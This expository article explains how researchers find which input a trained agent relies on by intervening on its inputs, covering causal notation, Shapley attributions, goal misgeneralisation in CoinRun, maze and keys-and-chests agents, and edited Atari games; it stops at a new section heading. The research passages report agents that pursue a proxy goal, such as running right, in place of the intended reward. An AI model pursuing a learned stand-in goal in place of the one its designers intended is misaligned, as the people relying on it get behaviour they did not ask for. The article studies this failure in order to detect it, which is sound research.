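# Finding which signal a trained policy relies on by changing its inputs

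## What it means for a trained policy to rely on a signal

A policy is the rule that a trained agent uses to turn observations into actions. The agent can be a program that plays a video game, a network that steers a car, a robot arm, or a language model that operates a computer. Engineers seldom write the rule themselves. They run a training procedure that searches for a rule with good results on examples, but such a rule can still respond to the wrong thing. Suppose every pedestrian in a delivery robot's training videos wore a yellow vest. The robot may have learned to stop for people or for vests, and nobody can tell which by watching it stop for people in vests.

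Researchers test which signal a trained policy relies on by changing its inputs and recording whether it then acts differently. They might hide part of an image, move an object, contradict an instruction or randomly vary many details of a scene. These are black-box tests, which require access to the policy's inputs and outputs but not to its internal workings. How much such a test establishes depends a good deal on what "relying on a signal" means, since the everyday phrase has several meanings.

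### Agents and how they learn

At each step, an agent receives an observation, which may have several separable parts, or input channels, such as a camera image, a speed reading and a text instruction. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent takes one of them. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes this process as a loop. The action changes the state of the world, the agent receives a new observation and updates whatever memory it has, and it uses that memory to choose the next action. A rollout is one run of this loop from the first step to the last.

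In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. The agent tries out actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of later rewards, usually with distant ones counting for less. Imitation learning needs no reward because it uses an expert's demonstrations of the task. In its simplest version, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's action from the observation.

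Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its return, and behavioural cloning scores it by how closely it matches the expert. Neither scores the reason for an action, so two rules that choose the same actions in every training situation get the same score. Which rule training produces then depends on other things, such as which cue the network learns more easily.

### Seeing a signal and setting it

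A hypothetical warehouse robot stops when a lamp is on and a bell rings. In training, the lamp and the bell always went on and off together. An engineer finds in the training logs that the robot stopped every time the lamp was on, so P(stop | lamp on) = 1. The figure is correct, but the engineer can't tell from it whether the robot relies on the lamp, because a robot with its camera unplugged could have produced the same logs by stopping for the bell.

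What the engineer needs is the probability of a stop when somebody switches the lamp on, whatever the bell is doing. The usual notation for this is P(stop | do(lamp on)), where "do" marks a variable that an experimenter sets from outside instead of waiting to observe it at that value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler, an example they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The time of year *t* influences both how long the sprinkler runs, *d*, and how much it rains, *r*; sprinkler and rain together determine how slippery the pavement is, *s*. Somebody who merely notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes has also learned something about the season, and hence about the rain. Somebody who sets the timer to ten minutes has learned nothing about either. In symbols:

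- seeing *d*: p(t | d) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)
- setting *d*: p(t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

Only the factor for the season differs, but that factor carries the whole misleading association.

Observing that a variable has some value is equivalent to setting it to that value only if nothing else in the system causes the variable, as *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) points out. An experimenter can meet this condition by assigning the value purely at random. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, prove that under such assignment, there is a plain association between the variable and the outcome exactly when the variable has a causal effect on the outcome. The proof also requires that every value of interest can come up, and that the recorded outcome is the one the assigned value produces. Many tests of trained agents randomise the cue for this reason.

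Watching a policy without intervening may give no evidence of which signal it relies on, however long one watches. Déletang and colleagues placed a red and a blue agent in a corridor where both stepped left or right at the same time. One led and the other copied it, except for a random move one time in ten. Observation left the probability that blue was the leader at 0.5, whatever the pair did. The analysts then forced red to step left. If blue went right, the probability that blue was leading rose to 0.823, and if blue also went left, it fell to 0.361.

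### A definition of reliance

Let X be the signal in question, and let *z* be everything else that the policy has to go on at that moment, including any memory. Let S be a stated set of situations. The policy's reliance on X is then

R(x, x′) = average over *z* in S of D[ π(· | do(X = x), z), π(· | do(X = x′), z) ]

where π(· | …) is the policy's probability distribution over actions and D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. A convenient choice is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities: it is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. In practice the tester copies a situation, changes X in the copy, leaves the rest alone and runs the policy on both versions. The edit has to be a fair one, since an input unlike anything in training may upset the policy merely by being strange, and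 a clumsy edit (a "fat-hand" intervention) changes other relevant features as well.

Raskutti and colleagues define causal relevance similarly, as the largest distance between the outcome distributions that any two settings of a feature can produce. However, their version pools the other features before comparing, which is a drawback here. Suppose an agent turns left if two switches agree and right if they differ, and each switch is up half the time. Whether the left-hand switch is forced up or down, the agent turns left in half of all cases. The pooled comparison therefore gives zero, although flipping that switch always reverses the agent's action. Comparing within each situation first and then averaging gives 1.

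A claim that a policy relies on a signal is incomplete without the set S. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward in a square room, always placing the reward in the southern quadrant, and then tested it with the reward in each quadrant. The agent collected the reward in 98.6 per cent of runs in the south, 71.1 in the west, 50.7 in the east and 23.0 in the north. Its success rate is therefore about 61 per cent over an even mixture of the four quadrants, but 98.6 per cent over the original southern set. Reliance also depends on the set, as in the example of the lamp and the bell.

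### The lamp and the bell

Four simple rules fit everything that the warehouse robot met in training.

| Rule | Lamp on, bell ringing | Lamp on, bell silent | Lamp off, bell ringing | Lamp off, bell silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | stop | stop | go | go |
| Bell only | stop | go | stop | go |
| Either | stop | stop | stop | go |
| Both | stop | go | go | go |

Training contained only the two outer columns, where the rules all agree. The list includes every rule consistent with training. There are sixteen ways to assign "stop" or "go" to four cells, and training fixes two of the cells, which leaves four possible rules.

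Now suppose the engineer starts from an ordinary stop, with lamp and bell both on, and switches the lamp off. The robot still stops. This result fits both "bell only", under which the lamp plays no part, and "either", under which the lamp alone would stop the robot if the bell were silent. If the engineer then turns the lamp back on and silences the bell, an "either" robot stops again. Since neither removal has an effect, the two results could be misread as showing that the robot uses neither cue, when it responds to both.

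The same problem arises inside neural networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal activations between a normal and a corrupted run, distinguishes components joined by AND from components joined by OR. Corrupting one input of an AND changes the output, but corrupting one input of an OR does not, because the other input is enough. Restoring one input in an otherwise corrupted run restores the output of an OR but not of an AND. For the robot, taking a cue away from a full scene therefore reveals the "both" rule, and adding a cue to an empty scene reveals the "either" rule. Telling all four rules apart requires the results from both middle columns, together with the two that training has already supplied.

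Measured reliance can depend on which situations are tested. Let *p* be the share of test situations in which the bell rings. Reliance on the lamp is 1 under "lamp only" and 0 under "bell only", whatever *p* is. Under "either" it is 1 − *p*, since the lamp matters only when the bell is silent, and under "both" it is *p*. A tester who starts only from successful stops has set *p* to 1, and will report no reliance on the lamp for an "either" robot and total reliance for a "both" robot. At *p* = ½ the two rules score the same, so the average cannot replace the table it summarizes.

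In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues studied image classifiers, which make one decision per image and so involve no rollouts. They trained the networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all pointed to the same label, then tested them on images that combined these features in every possible way. The networks relied far more on colour than on the other cues. Accuracy was near 100 per cent when the testers scored the answers by colour, and for two of the three network types it was at the chance level of 33.3 per cent when they scored by any other cue. This kind of test covers only the cues that the tester has thought of, and the results on photographs of faces suggest that the networks also used some cue that nobody had labelled. Age, gender and ethnicity together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy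 on images of the training type.

The number of rules that fit the training data also grows quickly with the number of cues. Three on-off cues give eight combinations, and training would again fix the response to two of them, leaving 64 possible rules. Removing the cues one at a time is then no longer enough to tell the rules apart, even in principle, because "stop if at least one cue is on" and "stop if at least two are on" give the same result whichever cue is removed.

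Some methods therefore condense the table into one number per cue. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. A cue's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that cue is revealed, taken over every order in which the cues could be revealed one at a time. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply it to a vehicle that reads a direction and a distance off road signs. One version of the vehicle uses only the direction, and a second can work out its turn from either item. Both always turn right when the whole sign is visible. The Shapley values for turning right are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance in the first version, and 0.25 for each item in the second.

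These numbers depend on what we assume the policy does while a cue is still unknown. One option, which corresponds to seeing, is to fill in the unknown cue with values that accompany the known one in the data. This fails for the warehouse robot because lamp and bell always coincide in the data, so knowing one amounts to knowing both. If both cues were on in half of the training situations, the lamp receives a credit of ¼ for an ordinary stop under all four rules, even "bell only". The other option, which corresponds to setting, is to draw the unknown cue independently of the known one. The lamp's credit is then ½ under "lamp only", 0 under "bell only", ⅛ under "either" and ⅜ under "both", because the calculation now runs the policy in the two middle columns.

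*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the independent draw on causal grounds. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the other option, filling in from the data. They object that independent draws can produce combinations that correspond to no valid state, where a policy's response is hard to interpret. The objection is reasonable, and any test that takes a policy outside its training situations must address it. But filling in from the data measures how much information a cue carries about the action, not whether the cue changes the action. The independent draw is therefore better for measuring reliance as defined above.

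### One decision and a whole rollout

So far the comparison has concerned a single decision with everything else fixed, but an agent's action also changes what it observes next. If the robot fails to stop, it rolls on into another aisle and its later observations all differ, including many where the lamp is irrelevant. A tester can therefore measure a second quantity by setting X to different values at some step, letting each rollout continue, and comparing where the rollouts end or what return they collect. A simulator helps a great deal with this. Déletang and colleagues could rewind a run to any point, change one thing and continue with the same random seed, so the difference was not due to luck.

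A signal can affect a decision without affecting the outcome. At the first junction in Beechey and colleagues' example, the direction on the sign determines which way the vehicle turns, but both roads to the destination are equally long, so the expected return is 8 with or without the sign. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. Hiding the direction at that junction alone lowers the expected return of the direction-following vehicle from 9 to 4.

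A signal can also govern the result even if changing it at the time of a late decision has no effect. Déletang and colleagues trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a tile at the entrance, grass or sand, indicated whether the reward lay to the left or the right. The agents could see only one tile around them. An agent with no internal memory still reached the correct end in about 98 per cent of runs. By the time it had to turn, the entrance tile was out of sight, so changing the tile then could not have altered the turn. The agent had apparently stored the information in its position by walking along the wall on the side of the reward. When the researchers pushed it across to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in 10.7 per cent of runs after a grass tile and 0.4 per cent after sand. An agent with internal memory recovered from the push almost every time.

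This causes a problem for imitation learning that is central to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A cloned driver can predict an expert's individual decisions very well and still drive badly, for instance because it brakes only once the dashboard's brake light is on. The expert's actions produced the observations in the demonstrations, but the clone's own actions produce them on the road, so a low error on single decisions does not guarantee good driving over a whole rollout.

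### Inputs, goals and causes in training

Suppose the full table shows that the warehouse robot follows the lamp. This establishes which input changes the robot's action, but not what goal the policy pursues or which feature of the training data led it to follow the lamp, though people readily infer both.

A robot that stops for the lamp may be avoiding collisions, collecting a reward that its designers paid for stopping, or pursuing no goal at all. All three explanations fit the same four cells. To tell them apart, a tester needs a list of candidate goals and situations in which those goals would require different actions. An example from Déletang and colleagues shows how much the conclusion depends on the list. They assumed that an unknown agent loved either red pills or green pills, and saw it take a red one. They inferred with probability 0.996 that it loved red pills, and predicted with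 probability 0.992 that it would have taken the red pill in another room too. These probabilities are so high because the analysis allowed only two types of agent and left out others, such as one that simply takes the nearest pill. Déletang and colleagues concede that such claims have no basis without a suitable reference population.

Tests on a finished network cannot confirm why training led it to rely on a particular signal; that requires changing the training and training again. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, colour and shape predicted the label equally well, so predictive value cannot explain why the networks preferred colour. Their explanation is that networks favour cues with a short description, and that colour is the simplest of the set. When they left colour out of the competing cues, the networks preferred scale instead.

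*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes studying how a shortcut develops from testing a network that is already trained. Its "learning-path" experiments vary how often an object's texture matches its class during training. Its "frozen-probe" audits leave the network unchanged and fit only a new classifier on top, which shows how easily a shortcut can arise from the network's existing representation, but not how that representation developed. For the warehouse robot, a learning-path experiment would be to train several new robots with a lamp that fails, say, one time in ten, and fill in the table for each.

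## Moving objects and rewards in small simulated worlds

Telling the warehouse robot's four rules apart required situations that its training never produced. In a small simulated world, a researcher can create such situations with little effort, for example by putting the reward at the other end of a corridor, changing the floor or opening a door, and then run the same agent a thousand times. The worlds in this section are grids, platform games and Atari games. In most of them, an agent has learned to reach a reward that was always in the same place or beside the same cue, and the researcher then moves the reward or the cue.

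### A simulator that can rewind

Déletang and colleagues separated the trainer, who produced the agents, from the analyst, who had to work out what drove the agents' behaviour. The analyst knew nothing about the training and did not look inside the networks, but had a simulator, a simple causal model and some ready-made agents for comparison.

The simulator depends on a trick with randomness. A program that uses random numbers repeats itself exactly if it starts from the same seed, the number that determines all its "random" draws. With the seed ω fixed, each step of a run follows from the one before:

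- world state: w(t) = W(w(t−1), a(t−1), ω)
- observation: o(t) = O(w(t), ω)
- memory: m(t) = M(m(t−1), o(t), ω)
- action: a(t) = A(m(t), ω)

The analyst can therefore rewind to any step, change the seed, a state, an observation or an action, and run a new branch from there. The new branch matches the original run up to the change.

A full run contains too much detail to reason about, so the analyst reduces it to a few variables, such as where the reward was and which end of the maze the agent reached, and states which of them can influence which. The analyst then estimates the probabilities from counts over 1,000 runs. The counts start with one imaginary run for each possible outcome (a "flat prior"), so when there are two possible outcomes, an agent that succeeds in all *n* of its runs gets an estimated success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is always below 1. For 250 runs this is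 0.996, a figure that recurs in the results below and probably means that the agent never failed. With no runs, the estimate is ½.

### Grass, sand and the missing cells

The first test used a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the left or right end. Agent A trained on only two kinds of maze, one floor always with the pill on the left and the other always with the pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. The analyst picked one of agent A's two familiar mazes at random, tossed a coin to decide whether to switch the pill to the other end, and let the agent run. In a second experiment, the analyst randomized the floor instead of the pill's position.

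| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill is observed on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is observed on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst sets the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the analyst sets the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst sets the floor paired with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
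| right, when the analyst sets the floor paired with right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Anyone who only watched the agents would have rated them equally. When the analyst moved the pill, agent A found it about half the time because it was relying on the floor.

The third and fourth rows come from the adjustment formula, a standard tool for turning observed frequencies into the effect of an intervention. Let R be the pill's location, F the floor and T the end that the agent reaches. Then:

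- observing: P(T = left | R = left) = Σ over *f* of P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)
- setting: P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ over *f* of P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

The two lines treat the agent's behaviour the same way and differ only in how they weight the two floors. In the familiar mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the floor paired with left, so the first line gives that floor a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The second line weights each floor by its overall frequency, about one half. Agent A goes left almost always on one floor and almost never on the other, which averages to roughly ½. Its two scores, 0.536 and 0.473, add up to about 1, as they would if the agent followed only the floor and one floor came up slightly more often by chance. The formula is valid only if the floor accounts for the whole association between the pill's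 location and anything else that affects where the agent goes.

It also requires knowing how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is the one paired with right, which the familiar mazes cannot show. When the analyst only observes, the cell for this case has a weight of zero, so it doesn't matter that it is empty. When the analyst sets the pill's position, the cell has a weight of one half. Even a million more mazes of the same two kinds would leave it empty. The counting rule would fill it with ½ by default, and the formula would return 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.748 for both agents. That looks like a reasonable estimate, but no runs support the second term. Switching the pill provided the missing runs.

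Moving the pill showed that agent A does not rely on it, but did not show what the agent relies on instead. To find that out, the analyst had to suspect the floor and run another experiment. Déletang and colleagues point out that anyone could spot the floor as a possible signal by looking at their maze, but that this will not be true in general.

### A wall, a leader and a key

The push across the corridor, described earlier, tests a causal diagram in which the cue at the entrance can influence the agent's final turn through the agent's position in the corridor, its internal memory, or both. Pushing the agent to the other wall breaks the route through position, so any remaining influence of the cue must come through memory.

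In the square room where one agent had trained with rewards only in the south, a control agent trained with rewards placed anywhere. The control scored between 0.985 and 0.988 in every quadrant, so the northern rewards were reachable and the first agent's failures came from its training. On the southern test set alone, the first agent scored 0.965 and the control 0.988, a gap that few people would have investigated.

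The leader and imitator test is the clearest example of how an intervention produces evidence. Suppose the imitator matches the leader nine times in ten. If blue leads, forcing red to the left has no effect on blue, which still goes right half the time. If red leads, blue copies it and goes right only one time in ten. If both were equally likely to be the leader beforehand, the probability that blue leads is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 after blue goes right and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 after it goes left. The earlier estimates from simulated runs are close to both figures.

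The last case concerns how a signal has its effect. A reward lies behind a door that is open or closed at random, and a key lies in the room. Agent A trained with both kinds of door, agent B only with closed ones. When the analyst decided whether agent A got the key, its success rate was 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it, so the key affected its success. When the agent chose for itself, the rates were similar, 0.974 with the key and 0.989 without it, because it left the key behind only when the door was open.

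Opening or closing the door also changed whether agent A took the key: it did so in 0.998 of runs with a closed door and 0.513 with an open one. Agent B took it in at least 0.996 of runs either way. Déletang and colleagues chained the two links together to estimate the door's effect on success through the key:

f(door) = Σ over *k* of P(success | do(key = k)) · P(key = k | do(door))

For agent A this gives 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978 for a closed door and 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744 for an open one. The difference is 0.2338, compared with 0.0014 for agent B. The 0.744 is not an observed success rate, since agent A succeeded in 0.995 of runs with the door open. It combines how often the agent takes the key when the door is open with the value of a key averaged over open and closed doors. The result is good evidence that agent A's key-taking depends on the door and agent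 B's does not, but agent A's key-taking rates of 0.998 and 0.513 are more direct evidence of its dependence.

### When the agent cannot be run again

All of these experiments require a simulator and an agent to run in it. If the agent acts in the real world, or belongs to a company that won't share it, a tester may have to work out what would have happened under other conditions from one recorded run. The earlier example of the red and green pills imitates this situation. An unknown agent took the red pill in one room, and the analysts had to say what it would have done in the other.

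They never ran the unknown agent again, but trained a red-seeking and a green-seeking agent for comparison. Their answer of 0.992 is 0.996 × 0.996, for a red-seeking agent that takes red again, plus a negligible term for a green-seeking agent that takes red by mistake both times. The calculation uses no data on the unknown agent's behaviour in the other room.

The result is fragile because it considers only two types of agent. If a nearest-pill agent is added as a third, equally likely type, and red was nearer in the first room but green is nearer in the second, the one observation fits a red-lover and a nearest-pill agent equally well. The probability of red in the second room then drops from 0.992 to about one half. A rerun would distinguish these two types in seconds.

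### A coin that moves

Déletang and colleagues built a trap into their worlds. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) instead looked for traps in Procgen, an existing set of games that generates a new level for every run so that agents cannot memorise the levels. In CoinRun, one of these games, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the run. The coin is always at the far right, against a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels.

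The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places. The agent still dodged the hazards and crossed the level, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but earns little reward, and acts as if it were pursuing a different reward that had coincided with the real one in training. If the agent loses its skills in new surroundings, it has a capability failure instead.

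An agent that runs from left to right will hit some coins by accident, so testing whether it ignores them requires a baseline. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. The real agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline implied, so it may have had a slight tendency to collect coins. The difference could also come from the agent surviving longer and therefore passing more coins. *CoinRun* (2023) found an overperformance of 3.63 per cent in its own standard agent, and considers it plausible that this came only from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

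In the next experiment, the coin was placed randomly in some of the training levels. With 2 per cent of levels randomised, the agent missed the coin far less often, and raising the share helped further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) is an earlier account of the work. One of its readers, adamShimi, estimated that randomising 2 per cent of levels cut the misses by about two thirds, and noticed that the agent died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. Varying the coin's position a little in every level also works. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

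Reliance on location was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and when they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region of that corner, using region sizes from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

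In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of training levels must separate the true goal from its stand-in to prevent goal misgeneralization. They varied the share from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three grid worlds. With cheese that usually lay in a corner, and in a game of keys and chests, ordinary training failed until the share reached about 10 per cent. When the stand-in was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough. The necessary share therefore depends on the task, and CoinRun's 2 per cent is a poor guide to other tasks.

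Training may fail to correct an agent that pursues a stand-in for the intended goal if levels that separate the two goals are rare. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that separate the goals. An agent that always pursues the stand-in does perfectly on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each separating level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy, though the argument doesn't show that it will.

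The same researchers also tried training methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and what the agent gets. An agent that pursues the stand-in has high regret on exactly the levels that expose it, so these methods train it on more of them. In the corner task, all of the methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels separated the goals. However, the methods cannot replay a level that never comes up, and in the keys-and-chests game one of them did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best achievable return. The researchers also used counterfactual edits to see where each agent failed, running it in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. The resulting maps show that agents succeed at more cheese positions as the share of separating levels rises.

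### From missing the coin to wanting to go right

Langosco and colleagues describe their CoinRun agent as having learned to "move right". Moving the coin does not establish this on its own, because the agent might instead be heading for the end wall. The researchers tested this possibility by making the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

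During training, one part of the network, the "critic", estimates how much reward is still to come, and another part, the "actor", learns from those estimates. The actor is the policy itself. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the runs with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent touched the wall, then fell as it went through. The critic's estimates therefore fit the goal of getting to the wall, while the actor's behavior fits going right, so anyone who inferred the policy's aim from the critic would have been wrong.

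The permeable wall rules out one rival explanation but not others. Every successful training run ended beside the wall, so the agent never learned what to do after reaching it. A policy that presses "right" unless an obstacle requires another action would also pass through 114 times out of 114, and it is odd to say that such a policy wants anything. A better test of whether the agent wants to get further right would be a level where the only route there begins with a long detour to the left.

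Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion for distinguishing goal-seeking agents from "devices", which are fixed rules that respond to what they observe. They compare how probable a path is under a mixture of agents with how probable it is under a mixture of devices. A path counts as goal misgeneralisation only if it earns low reward and is more probable under the agent mixture. The criterion worked on a small grid, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the old goal came from an agent, and 0.0674 for a path that was random until it met a memorised route. But the researchers constructed these paths by hand, and they say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the evidence that the agent has a goal comes from watching its behaviour and from the wall test.

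"Wants the corner" describes the agent less well in the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco's agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and it went to the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances (from the corner to the cheese, and from the split to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line) predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the path to it was long.

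Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. The same data would also fit a single rule that weighs the pull of nearby cheese against the pull of the corner, and the behaviour gives little reason to prefer either description. Both are better than "wants the corner", which makes the wrong prediction in most of these mazes. Even the richer description fails to predict about one choice in six. Dorn, Alex and Krueger report the same difficulty in a simpler environment in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice among them often could not be explained.

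The keys-and-chests game has a similar gap between behaviour and description. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. They describe its aim as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi proposes "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". Under that description, runs in which the inventory does not distract the agent would end differently.

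### Colour against shape

When two cues conflict, neither choice has to be a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Training had rewarded the colour and the shape equally, so the result shows the network's preference between them. Scimeca and colleagues also found a preference for colour in image classifiers.

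A much larger experiment found the opposite preference, with agents usually favouring shape over colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. Some agents had one target, and others had two in sequence. The researchers then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects with 100 runs per pair. A cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, so which cue prevails seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes available.

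With so many pairs, Brown and Young could check whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score A − score B), where the logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required its choices to be consistent.

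Training agents on the same two targets in the reverse order could also change their final preferences considerably. Agents kept favouring features of their first target after training on the second, even if the second lacked those features. When the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second target's new features. A tester who knows only the last stage of an agent's training may therefore miss the cue the agent relies on.

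### Atari games with one thing changed

Old Atari games are the most widely used tests of reinforcement learning. Their source code is not public, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, edited the games by overwriting the console's working memory during play. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of the edits are meant to make the game easier or keep its difficulty the same, because a lower score in a harder game could simply reflect the added difficulty.

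In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. The edit freezes that paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This does not make the ball harder to return, but an agent that had been inferring the ball's height from that paddle loses its cue. Maps of which pixels matter to the agent cannot show whether it relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

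The scores below are typical results for agents trained with DQN, PPO or IMPALA on the original games only.

| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, agent's character red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 6 (from 27) | 39 (from 31) | 11 (from 33) |
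| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, all blocks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies static | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The Pong result is strong evidence that the DQN and PPO agents depended on the opponent's movement, and IMPALA's small drop shows that the game can be played without it. The Freeway results are harder to interpret. The player has to get a chicken across a road, which is trivial when no car moves. Yet stopping the cars in the lanes ruined the PPO agent and did not hurt IMPALA, while stopping them at the edge ruined IMPALA and did not hurt PPO. If either agent simply needed moving traffic, both edits should have hurt it. No agent had seen stopped cars in training, so part of the loss may also come from the unfamiliar images.

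In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. The edit removes the monkeys and the danger they pose. Blüml and colleagues say that the agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. That strategy earned points in the original game, so it did not come from a misleading cue, and the edit removed what the agents were rewarded for. A score near zero shows that they could not switch to the fruit or the joey, but not whether they used the monkeys as a signal for what to do or as a source of points.

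To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues subtract what a random player earns in each version and divide by the original margin:

change = [(edited score − random score in edited game) − (original score − random score in original game)] / |original score − random score in original game|

A value of −1 means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its margin over random play in 10 of 15 selected games, and the other algorithms lost more. Agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of pixels handled colour changes well, but they still failed under most changes to the rules.

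About 130 people played the same 15 pairs of games and scored higher on the edited version in 13 of them. This supports the claim that the edits make the games easier, but the comparison between people and agents is uneven. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 more, and played the edited version last, so some of the gain may come from practice. People could also learn while playing the edited version for 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. The researchers had also picked the 15 edits partly because most agents did badly on them.

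Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 of the games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules themselves. HackAtari could remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but could not move the ladders, because their positions are not in the working memory. JAXtari can move the ladders, and it can also turn a bonus into a penalty. Agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again lost points under most edits, including some that only swapped the pictures of objects. Delfosse and colleagues warn that certain edits change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes the comparison ambiguous. They recommend reporting results separately for changes to appearance, to the workings of the game and to the reward. An agent can train on 100 million steps of a rebuilt game in under an hour on a single graphics processor. This makes it practical for a researcher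 who suspects that agents rely on a cue to weaken its link with the reward in training and see whether new agents still depend on it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

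## Imitation learning with and without a misleading input

In the mazes and platform games, the misleading cue was a feature of the level, such as the wall that always stood beside the coin. In imitation learning, the training data can contain misleading cues that nobody put there, because an expert's actions leave traces in the recording. When a driver brakes, a dashboard lamp lights up and the speed reading drops, and a network trained to predict braking can use either trace.

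### How an effect comes to look like a cause

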